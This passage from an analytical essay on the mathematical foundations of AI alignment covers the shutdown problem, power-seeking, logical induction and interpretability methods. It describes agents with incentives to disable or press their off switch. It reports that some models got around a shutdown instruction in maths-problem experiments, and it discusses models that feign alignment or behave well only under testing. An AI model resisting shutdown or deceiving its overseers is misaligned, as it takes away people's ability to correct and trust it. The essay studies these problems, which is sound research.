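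Christiano had defined an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. Expected utility gives a meaning to "trying", because a decision theorist can say that a chess program "wants" to win if it chooses as though winning had a high utility, without claiming that it has feelings. "What the operator wants" would have to be a second utility function, which nobody can write down. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) considers a simpler goal, making as much diamond as possible. Diamond can be defined by the arrangement of its atoms, but a system that models the world with quantum physics would still need a way to find the atoms in its model. Much of the work in decision theory has therefore concerned a narrower property, accepting correction, which would let people fix a utility function they had got wrong.

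### Mixing two utility functions

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with its creators' attempts to correct it. Most goals give an agent a reason not to, because it will achieve less of its present goal if people change that goal or turn it off. As a test case they imagined an agent with a shutdown button, and looked for a utility function under which the agent would

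1. shut down when the programmers press the button,
2. not stop them from pressing it,
3. not press it itself or cause them to press it,
4. build other agents only if those agents obey the button too, and
5. otherwise pursue its ordinary goal.

The obvious method is to give the agent its ordinary utility function unless someone presses the button, and to reward it for shutting down if someone does. Suppose the ordinary goal is worth 10, the programmers press the button half the time, and shutting down after a press is worth c. An agent that leaves the button alone expects 5 + c/2. If it can disable the button at a loss of 1, it gets 9 for certain, so it will do that whenever c is below 8. If it can press the button itself, it gets c for certain, so it will do that whenever c is above 10. Soares and colleagues proved that some value of c is always too low and some value too high, and noted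 that the safe range narrows as the agent loses less by tampering. The safe range also depends on how much the ordinary goal is worth. If the agent wins a lottery that raises that worth to 1,000, a c of 9 gives it a strong reason to disable the button.

Stuart Armstrong's remedy, utility indifference, recalculates the reward for shutting down so that it always equals what the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. The agent then gains nothing by sacrificing its ordinary goal to make a press more or less likely, and it still shuts down when told. But Soares and colleagues showed that it acts exactly like an agent that believes nobody will ever press the button, which leads to strange behaviour. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so that watching the coin has an expected value of 5. The agent can also build a small arm that presses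 the button on tails. An unpressed button would then imply heads, which is worth 10, and the correction would give the agent 10 after a press as well, so it builds the arm.

Such an agent also won't put any effort into making its creations obey. If it writes software for construction machinery, it won't do even a minute of extra work to make the machines stop on command, however much damage they would do if they kept running after a shutdown command. Soares and colleagues left the problem open and suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation.

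### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell proposed a different approach in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). Their system is designed to satisfy a particular person's preferences but is uncertain what they are, so it can learn about them from the person's decision to turn it off.

Suppose the system is considering an action that is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts without asking, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it turns itself off, the value is 0. It can also propose the action and let the person decide. A person who always judges correctly allows the action when it is good and turns the system off when it is bad, so deferring has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.

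Now suppose the person judges correctly only with probability p. Deferring gives +10 when the action is good and the person allows it, and −10 when it is bad and the person allows it by mistake:

0.6 × 10p − 0.4 × 10(1 − p) = 10p − 4.

This is more than 2 only if p is above 0.6. In general, if the system thinks the action is good with probability q, and q is above one half, it defers only if p is greater than q. A system that is 99 percent sure expects 9.8 from acting, and only 9.4 from deferring to a person who is right 95 percent of the time. So the incentive to defer disappears as the system becomes more confident, which is fine if the confidence is justified.

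The result also requires the system to want what the person wants, which *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) calls a difficult open problem. According to *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), people want a shutdown button as a last resort for when something has gone wrong, so it should not depend on a flawless description of the system's goals and initial beliefs. Soares and colleagues similarly worried that a system programmed to maximise people's inner satisfaction, and left to find out what satisfies them, might investigate which drugs work best and resist anyone who tried to stop it from handing them out.

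### Thornley's three theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley calls the design of artificial agents that behave as we want "constructive decision theory". *The shutdown problem* (Thornley 2024) shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain conditions will behave badly, so a safe agent must violate at least one of those conditions.

The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Its conditions include having transitive preferences, thinking at least one step ahead, preferring better odds of a better outcome, and not caring about tampering for its own sake. If such an agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press to what it expects after one, it will always try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will always try to cause one.

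An agent might avoid both by having no preference about the button. The Second Theorem shows that this is rare for a useful agent whose preferences are complete. Suppose an agent can discover between 0 and 5 facts in either a short run or a long run. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. If it is indifferent between 3 facts in a short run and 2 in a long run, it must prefer 3 facts in a long run to 3 in a short one. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs. It has a reason to manipulate the button in at least 30.

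In these two theorems, the agent loses nothing by tampering. The Third Theorem adds a loss, and shows that an agent willing to give up something now for a larger gain later will sometimes accept that loss to manipulate the button. The more patient the agent is, the larger the loss it will accept. Patience is part of what makes an agent useful, so a designer cannot simply remove it.

Thornley's preferred solution is to drop completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can regard two options as incomparable, so slightly improving one doesn't make the agent prefer it. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tried this in 2026 by training agents in small grid worlds, where the agents collected coins and could press a button to lengthen their run. The reward trained the agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length and to choose at random between lengths, and they learned to do both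 almost perfectly.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this makes agents worse at their jobs. Suppose a short run yields 1 coin and a long run yields 100. An agent trained this way chooses each run half the time and averages 50.5 coins, while an ordinary agent chooses the long run and collects 100. Cullen's team measured usefulness by comparing an agent's coins with the most it could have collected in a run of that length, so both agents get a perfect score.

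Thorstad also doubts that the First Theorem applies to the situations that matter most. The theorem's agent decides about the button before anyone has asked it to shut down. An urgent request is evidence that carrying on would be harmful, and an agent that cares at all about people's wishes might then prefer to stop. This is the same reasoning as in the off-switch game, and it has the same weakness of assuming that the agent cares. Thorstad replies that an agent that does not do everything people want is still far from one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. We can't tell from the theorem or the reply which kind of agent training produces.

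Shutdown experiments are hard to interpret. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown and answered more problems between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut this to 2 percent for o3, 0 for GPT-5 and 72 for Grok 4. According to Thorstad, a team at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply. The models may have preferred to stay on, or they may have been trying to follow two conflicting instructions. Assigning a model a utility function would require knowing what it does across many different choices, and this experiment offered only one.

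### Power-seeking and causal diagrams

Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) asked how common the incentive to avoid shutdown is among all possible goals. They define an agent's power in a situation as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. Suppose an agent can shut down, or stay on and then settle in any one of nine other final states. If every assignment of rewards to the ten final states is equally likely, and the agent is patient, shutting down is the best choice only one time in ten. Given any reward function that favours shutdown, we can swap the reward for being off with the reward for one of the other nine states to get one that favours staying on. Their theorems extend this idea to environments in which one choice leaves more options open than another.

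The theorems assume that the agent follows an optimal policy for its rewards in a finite environment it knows completely. They count goals but don't establish which ones training would produce. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that knowing what happens under most such swaps tells us little about how a particular agent will behave. Cardano's generation made a similar inference when it judged ciphers by their number of keys. The result also depends on which distribution one draws from, as with random satisfiability problems.

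In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to include the effects of training in the argument. They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its behaviour in training, and showed that in some unfamiliar situations nearly all of these functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad rejects the assumption because a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will probably not steal an albino one either. Replacing the assumption would require a theory of how training generalises, which researchers in singular learning theory are trying to develop.

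Tom Everitt and colleagues analyse incentives with causal influence diagrams, which have a point for each decision, each uncertain fact and the agent's utility, and an arrow wherever one directly affects another. If a system chooses posts to show a reader and is rewarded for clicks, arrows run from the posts to the reader's opinions and from the opinions to the clicks. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision through that thing to its utility, so this one may have an incentive to change the reader's opinions. A designer can remove the path by rewarding the system for the clicks that a model of the reader's original opinions would predict. The method does not require exact probabilities, but it does require the right diagram, and a missing arrow can hide an incentive.

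Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, applied such diagrams to shutdown. In their diagram, the system makes a first decision, the person responds, the system decides whether to obey, the system and any agents it has built either stop or continue, and the person receives some utility. A system solves the problem if the person's expected utility is not negative. They proved that three conditions are enough: the system and its agents all stop when the person tells them to, the person tells them to whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, and stopping immediately does no harm on average.

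The five requirements from Soares and colleagues describe how an agent should respond to people, while Carey and Everitt's definition describes how well people should fare. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, proved that neither implies the other. A system can obey every order and still do harm, or do good while resisting its operators. The rival definitions of secure encryption in the 1980s, by contrast, turned out to be equivalent.

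### Five utilities in order of priority

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single utility function with five. Nayebi proves that no single reward can meet all the requirements of Soares and colleagues in every environment if the agent can tamper with its reward and expects to gain from some catastrophes. From most to least important, the five utilities reward the agent for waiting for permission, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a breach of safety.

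Suppose the weights are 100, 70, 60, 50 and 1, and the task is worth between −10 and 10. If the agent acts without permission, its first score drops from +1 to −1, which lowers its total by 200 points. Under Nayebi's conditions it can recover at most 120 from truthfulness, 50 from reversibility and 20 from the task, or 190 in total, so it always waits, however confident it is. The agent in the off-switch game waits only when it expects the person to judge better than it can.

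An agent would have to learn these utilities. Nayebi bounds the probability of a violation in a single step by a constant times the error in the learned utilities. With the weights above and a penalty of at least 0.5 for any irreversible step, keeping that probability below 1 percent requires the learned total utility to be within about 0.008 of the true total, even if the agent plans perfectly. The error must stay this small for every possible history, including those absent from training, so measuring the average error on a test set does not establish it.

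The theorem for many steps is much weaker than it first appears. It discounts rewards by a factor of γ per step and requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is at least the sum of the first four weights. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight, so 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1. The theorem therefore covers only agents with γ below 1/9, which value a reward two steps away at less than 1/81 of the same reward today. Thornley's Third Theorem concerns the drawbacks of patience, but agents this impatient would be of little use. The bound on violations also includes the factor 1/γ raised to the number of steps minus one, which for ten steps is more than 387 million. Hybrid arguments in cryptography lose only a factor of ten over ten steps.

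An attacker might also alter the agent. Nayebi shows that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary altered agent will ever misbehave, a limit like the one Agarwal took from Rice's theorem. He then argues that a randomised polynomial-time check can decide whether an agent has zero probability of misbehaving within a fixed number of steps. This cannot be true of every agent unless satisfiability can be solved in randomised polynomial time. An agent could pick random values for the variables in a formula and misbehave if and only if they satisfy it, so its probability of misbehaving would be zero exactly when the formula has no solution.

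### Agents that know every consequence

Decision theory supplies the rule for winning in a form mathematicians can work with, but it puts no limit on what its agents can compute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces this to probability theory, which requires the probability of B to be at least that of A whenever A implies B. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, so an ideal reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2, without doing any calculation.

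The ideal agent in decision theory has unlimited computing power, like Shannon's eavesdropper, against whom no public-key cipher is secure. Cryptographic definitions cover every polynomial-time adversary, but standard decision theory has no corresponding class of agents. A theorem about ideal agents therefore cannot use the fact that some deceptions are too hard to carry out, or that some lies are too hard for a supervisor to detect.

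Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass began to fill this gap around 2010 with a version of game theory in which players choose programs, and a player's utility depends on the resources its program uses as well as the outcome of the game. Suppose an agent wins $10 for answering a hard yes-or-no question correctly, loses $10 for answering it wrongly, and gets $1 for declining. Working out the answer takes $12 of computer time. An ideal agent, whose computation is free, always answers. An agent that pays for its computation loses $2 if it works out the answer and breaks even on average if it guesses, so it declines.

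Familiar theorems can fail in this setting. In rock-paper-scissors, two players who each choose at random are in equilibrium, since neither can do better by changing strategy. If the game deducts slightly more from a player's payoff for choosing at random than for always playing rock, each player would do better by playing rock, but then the other would switch to paper. Halpern and Pass showed that such a game has no equilibrium. They also found that a special case of their framework is equivalent to a version of the simulator-based cryptographic definition of a secure protocol. So the two fields can share definitions, though somebody still has to specify an agent's goals and how much each step of computation reduces its payoff.

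### Logical induction

Garrabrant and colleagues dealt with the problem of the 87,653rd digit by treating a reasoner's beliefs as prices. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner that gives a claim a probability of 30 percent must buy or sell shares in it at 30 cents. A slow process proves theorems, and the reasoner revises its prices every day.

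Suppose a reasoner prices the claim that the n-th digit of π is a 7 at 30 cents for every n. About a tenth of the digits are 7s, so a trader who sells one share a day gains an average of 20 cents each time, and her profits grow without limit. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that runs in polynomial time can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Finding such a strategy corresponds to breaking a cipher, and the criterion covers every efficient trader just as semantic security covers every efficient eavesdropper. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) explains why this is useful. If some efficient method could find a pattern in mathematics that the prices missed, a trader could use it to make money, so the prices must come to reflect every such pattern.

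From this one requirement, Garrabrant and colleagues derived many of the properties that people had proposed for good reasoning about mathematics. In the limit, the reasoner's beliefs are consistent with one another. It learns to predict a program's outputs, often long before it could run the program. It learns to assign a probability of about 10 percent to each distant digit of π being a 7, if those digits are hard to predict. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own beliefs and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its current ones. This result bears on alignment because a system that improves itself has to reason about a successor that can work out things it can't.

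They also gave an algorithm that meets the criterion, with a proof that needs no assumption about hard problems. Cryptographers have never managed this for public-key encryption, where the honest users must be able to work with less computing time than the attacker. In logical induction, the reasoner can take much longer than any of the traders. Each day it considers more trading strategies and searches for prices that would keep them from profiting as a group. Garrabrant and colleagues describe the result as theoretically interesting but impractical. The algorithm wastes resources, the known bounds on how quickly its beliefs improve are poor, and it does not decide what to think about. It would also still meet the criterion if its prices on the first billion days were nonsense, because a finite number of bad days can't produce unlimited profits. Like the definition of a negligible function,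 the criterion doesn't constrain prices on any particular day.

It is also a criterion for beliefs, and a reasoner with excellent beliefs could have any goal. To build a definition of alignment on it, researchers would need a decision theory for agents that reason this way and a utility function to give them.

Some researchers who work on the foundations of agency worry that a full theory of reasoning with limited computation may be as hard as complexity theory itself. For example, an efficient reasoner might give each possible value of an uncomputed digit of π a probability of 10 percent. This is the best it can do only if no fast method predicts the digits better, and complexity theorists can seldom prove that no fast method exists for a problem. If the theory is that hard, researchers should not expect to have it before very capable AI arrives. One response is to study agents with unlimited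 computing power instead. But such a theory may leave out the part that alignment needs, because a system's trust in its own later conclusions is only in question when it can't work them all out now.

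## Can interpretability supply the missing foundation?

A model that pretends to be aligned can give the same answers as an aligned one in every test, so the difference between them must lie in how they arrive at those answers. Mechanistic interpretability studies the procedures inside trained networks that produce their behaviour. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. But researchers can read every number in a network while it runs, and change any of them to see what happens.

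If interpretability researchers could find the part of a network that encodes the model's beliefs, they could define an honest model as one whose answers match those beliefs. Honesty would then be a property of a mathematical object, as secrecy is a property of ciphertexts.

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. Researchers describe networks in terms of features, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, and circuits, the parts of a network that carry out some task, such as choosing "are" over "is". They disagree on what a feature is. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines it as a direction in the space of activations, which amounts to a weighted sum of them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) notes that the term can also mean a single neuron or a component of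 a circuit, and attributes the range of meanings to "genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis". *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) counts any component that meaningfully represents a model's internals in a way a human can understand, so whether something is a feature depends on the person interpreting it.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

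Causal abstraction, the most exact definition in interpretability, states when a network implements a given algorithm. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates it with a puzzle about two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. One algorithm checks whether the objects in each pair are the same, then compares the two results.

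Suppose a small network receives the objects as numbers x₁ to x₄, each 0 or 1. Its first two hidden units hold max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), so both are 0 when the first pair matches, and one is 1 when it does not. Two more units do the same for the second pair. To test whether the first two units hold the result of the algorithm's first check, we can run the network on 0, 0, 0, 0, where the answer is "yes", and give those two units the values they take on 0, 1, 0, 0. If the later layers treat the first pair as different, the network will now answer "no", as the algorithm does when we change the result of its first check in the same way.

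In general, write N(b; s) for the network's output on a base input b when the chosen units take the values they would have on a source input s. Write A(b; s) for the algorithm's output when one of its intermediate results comes from s in the same way. For that intermediate result, the network implements the algorithm if

N(b; s) = A(b; s)

for every b and s.

Trained networks usually spread information over many units, so researchers apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these and convert back. In a network trained on the puzzle, Geiger and others could not match individual units to the algorithm's steps, but they succeeded after rotating a layer's activations.

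### When every network matches every algorithm

The definition depends on which alignment maps researchers allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any reversible map is allowed, every network that solves a task counts as implementing every algorithm for it. The theorem assumes that there are countably many possible inputs, that different inputs always produce different activations, that every layer has activations leading to each possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

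The assumptions suggest why this happens. Because a layer's activations identify the input, the new coordinates still contain all the information about it. After a swap, they contain information from two inputs. The map can use that information to compute the algorithm's answer itself, then produce whichever activations make the network output it.

Sutter and his co-authors then tested maps that were themselves small neural networks. On the puzzle with two pairs, their most complex map made an untrained network agree with the algorithm on more than 80 percent of swaps. They also tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The maps reached 100 percent agreement on untrained models, which cannot do the task. The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, so these results go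 beyond it.

The philosophers Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, raised a similar problem. They argued that simple theories of what it means for a physical system to carry out a computation are trivial, because too many systems would qualify.

A security claim gets stronger as it covers more adversaries, but the claim that a network implements an algorithm gets weaker as more maps are allowed, because it requires only that one such map exists. Zero knowledge also requires only that a simulator exists, and cryptographers keep this requirement meaningful by limiting the simulator to polynomial time. The same limit on maps would not help causal abstraction, because the maps in these experiments were also efficient programs.

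Geiger and colleagues accept that a network may implement an algorithm under some very strange map, but deny that this explains much. A good explanation should predict what the network will do on new inputs. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, she should also solve it with arrows. Sutter's maps did badly on such a test, with low agreement when they were trained on sentences with one set of names and tested on sentences with others.

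This requirement is sensible, but it makes the definition depend on which new inputs people try. A model that pretends to be aligned may behave differently from an aligned one only on inputs unlike any that people have tried.

### Features that the network does not use

Many researchers restrict themselves to linear maps, which can only rotate and stretch the activations. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, found that these can mislead too. One of their tests concerns two-digit addition. A program could add 27 and 64 by noticing that 7 + 4 exceeds 9 and carrying a one to the tens. Suppose a network adds by some other method, but two of its activations happen to behave as follows. The first, c, is 3 if the sum needs a carry and −3 if it does not, and nothing later in the network uses it. The second, t, is normally 0, but the answer rises by ten if someone sets it to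 3 and falls by ten if someone sets it to −3. An alignment map can combine them into new coordinates u = c + t and w = c − t. Taking u from another sum then has this effect:

| Input | c | t | u | w | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 91 |
| 18 + 11 | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 29 |
| 27 + 64, with u from 18 + 11 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 3 | 81 |

The carrying algorithm gives 81 if the carry is removed, so u passes the test for being the carry, even though the network never carries anything. The map connects a signal the network does not use to a control it does not normally use for this purpose.

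Sutter, Yao and their co-authors proved that such a map exists whenever two directions of these kinds are separated clearly enough, regardless of how the features are related. They then found one in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, a language model. Rotation alone had failed to locate a carry, but a map that could also stretch two of the rotated coordinates succeeded. When they removed those two dimensions from the layer, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1 percent. They caution that the small drop is strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't rely on the supposed carry, because networks sometimes compensate for a missing part.

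The same could happen with a feature meant to represent what a model believes. Researchers might find a coordinate that separates true statements from false ones and changes the model's answers when they alter it, even though the unaltered model never uses it. Honesty defined by that coordinate would be a property of the map. To exclude such cases, a definition would have to state when two directions operate independently in a network, and Sutter and colleagues give only informal conditions for this.

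### How many explanations, and how hard to find?

A network's outputs cannot always show which algorithm it uses. In the puzzle with objects numbered 0 and 1, comparing the first object with the third and the second with the fourth always gives the same final answer as comparing the original pairs. Swapping activations is supposed to identify the algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether it does in networks that computed simple yes-or-no functions of a few bits and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of the same circuit, several algorithms that matched the same network, and several places in a network that matched the same algorithm.

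Different explanations of a network could still be equivalent for some purpose, such as predicting when it will fail, just as the rival definitions of secure encryption were equivalent. But someone would have to define that purpose and prove the equivalence.

Finding an explanation can also take too much computation. Suppose we build a network that outputs 1 exactly when its input satisfies a given formula, and ask for the smallest circuit that reproduces the network on every input. An empty circuit that always outputs 0 will do if the formula has no solution, but not otherwise. Anyone who could always find the smallest circuit could therefore solve satisfiability, which is NP-complete. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, a 2025 paper by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, studies problems of this kind. Circuits may still be easy to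 find in the networks developers train, because worst-case hardness does not make the instances used in practice hard, as the broken knapsack ciphers showed. In practice, researchers look for a circuit that reproduces the network on a sample of inputs, which is much easier but guarantees nothing about other inputs.

### Scoring an explanation by what it proves

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) proposes testing an explanation of a network by whether the explanation makes it easier to prove something about the network's accuracy. This test does not depend on anyone finding the explanation convincing.

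The paper's networks find the largest number in a list. If the list has four numbers from 0 to 63, one can prove exactly how accurate the network is by running it on all 64⁴ lists, about 16.8 million. Now suppose someone explains that the network gives each number a weight, gives larger numbers more weight, and outputs the number with the most. To prove the network is right on every list, one could then check the 64² = 4,096 pairs of numbers. If the larger number always gets more weight by a wide enough margin, the proof succeeds.

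In general, the proof has to assume the worst about everything the explanation leaves out, so it establishes only a lower bound on accuracy. If two explanations lead to equally long proofs, one guaranteeing 90 percent accuracy and the other 60, the first is better. A false explanation should give a poor guarantee or none at all. Choosing a more powerful map cannot make up for a false explanation, because the verification covers the network itself.

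Assuming the worst is also the method's main weakness. Suppose three parts of a network each add an error of up to 0.1 in either direction, with no pattern that anyone can describe. The errors will usually partly cancel, but the proof has to allow for a total of 0.3. A large network has many more such parts, so the guarantee may become worthless even if the explanation is right. The paper calls such errors "compounding structureless errors" and treats them as a key obstacle. Its experiments covered only single-layer networks that lacked some standard components, and the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights into how the networks work.

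The method also needs an exact statement of the task. "Outputs the largest number" is one, but "summarises the contract fairly" is not.

### Arguments weaker than proof

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, look for a way to reason about errors of this kind without assuming the worst. Mathematicians often estimate a quantity by presuming that its parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection. Near a million, about one number in 14 is prime. If whether a number is prime were unrelated to whether the number two above it is prime, about one number in 191 would begin a pair of twin primes, such as 11 and 13. But if a number is odd, so is the number two above it, which doubles the estimate. Accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on brings it to about one in 145, which fits the actual frequency well. This is not a proof, and a further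 argument could always change the estimate.

Christiano and his co-authors want a procedure, called a heuristic estimator, that takes such arguments and returns an estimate. Their main open problem is whether an estimator can accept valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones. They describe a simple estimator and show that it is inadequate.

An estimator would be useful for failures too rare to appear in tests. Suppose a model does something catastrophic only when three conditions hold at once, each on one input in 10,000. If the conditions are independent, the failure rate is one in a trillion. A developer might never see an example, but could work out the rate from the model's structure. If some part of the model made the conditions occur together, an estimate that accounted for this would be higher.

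This approach assumes that surprising facts about a computation have explanations. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns that assumption into a conjecture in complexity theory. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's view that if 11 percent of the digits of π were 3s, there would have to be a reason.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, networks of logic gates in which no two inputs give the same output. A reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random permutation, each of these inputs has about one chance in 1,024 of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. We would then expect about 1,024 such outputs, and the chance of none is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.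 Yet a circuit that flips every bit has property P, because it turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time verifier, which reads a circuit and a string of advice, such that

1. for every circuit with property P, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept, and
2. for 99 percent of random reversible circuits, no advice does.

The advice serves as an explanation. If the second condition covered every circuit without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = co-NP, which few complexity theorists expect. Given a formula, one can build a reversible circuit that leaves its input unchanged if the first n bits satisfy the formula and otherwise flips the last n bits. This circuit has property P exactly when the formula has no solution, so the verifier would be checking short proofs that formulas have no solution. The 99 percent version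 lets the verifier accept some circuits without property P. For example, if a circuit ignores a third of its bits and scrambles the rest, the chance that it has property P is about 37 percent. The verifier may have to accept all such circuits to accept the ones with property P.

An earlier version used circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could check that by trying a few random inputs, without needing an explanation. The center's researchers admit that the current version might have a similar flaw.

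Nobody has proved the computational no-coincidence conjecture, and its proposers at the Alignment Research Center suspect that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor refute it. Neyman has reported that in the center's experiments, small circuits with property P had a very obvious structure that explained it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under a further assumption, a weak form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. The conjecture still has much less support than the existence of one-way functions. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* estimates that between one and ten people work full-time on this approach.

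### Estimating without sampling

*Competing with sampling* describes a more concrete goal that researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) adopted in 2025, which is to predict a network's outputs better than one can by running it on random inputs. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of his own view, uses an example from number theory to show how such an estimate differs from a sample. Each number below 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we test 1,000 numbers, and 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. A sampler would estimate the average for all the numbers as 40/1,000, or 0.04. The alternative is to presume that the untested numbers average 0, because no argument suggests otherwise, and to count only the 40 points already found, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. This is much closer to the real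 average, which is almost zero.

The rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. It would be useful for a model that behaves well whenever it is being tested. For simple networks with random weights, the center has an algorithm that follows this rule and is more efficient than sampling on average. Trained networks have structure that random weights lack, and the algorithm would need advice about that structure. The same researcher writes that the group does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that it has no clear definition of "mechanistic", its word for estimates that follow the rule.

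Even if the no-coincidence conjecture is true, it guarantees only that a short explanation exists, and finding one could be infeasible. Someone could also hide a network's structure with an indistinguishability obfuscator, as in the attack on backdoor detectors. The center therefore plans to record structure as training creates it, instead of searching for it in the finished network.

### Observations or a foundation?

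*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the network in mechanistic interpretability as an object of "empirical mathematics". Researchers propose variables inside it, predict the effects of changing them, and test those predictions. On this description, interpretability mostly supplies observations that a theory would have to explain. A finding such as the missing carry in Llama can refute a claim about a model, but it cannot supply the terms for a definition that covers models nobody has examined. Goldwasser and Micali could write "for every polynomial-time adversary" because the class of polynomial-time algorithms was already defined and was the same across different kinds of computers. Nobody has a similar argument for allowing rotations but not stretches, or for defining features as directions.

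Causal abstraction and heuristic arguments are attempts to supply this vocabulary. With causal abstraction, researchers can already state a claim precisely enough for others to show that it is trivial. Cryptographers came to repair some of their definitions through this kind of criticism. A verifier like the one in the no-coincidence conjecture would go further by defining "this network has an explanation" without reference to human understanding. The center considers this necessary because it does not think it is safe to assume that people will be able to understand the structures that matter.

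Neither attempt settles which behaviour is good. The center's plan includes estimating how often a model will fail catastrophically and training it to lower that estimate, which requires a mathematical function that scores the model's outputs. The function may be slow and impractical, but it has to be well defined. It could defer to what the user would conclude after learning more. But it is hard to reward a system for making the world better by the user's eventual judgement without also rewarding it for influencing that judgement. The researcher calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and writes that the group has spent very little time on it recently.
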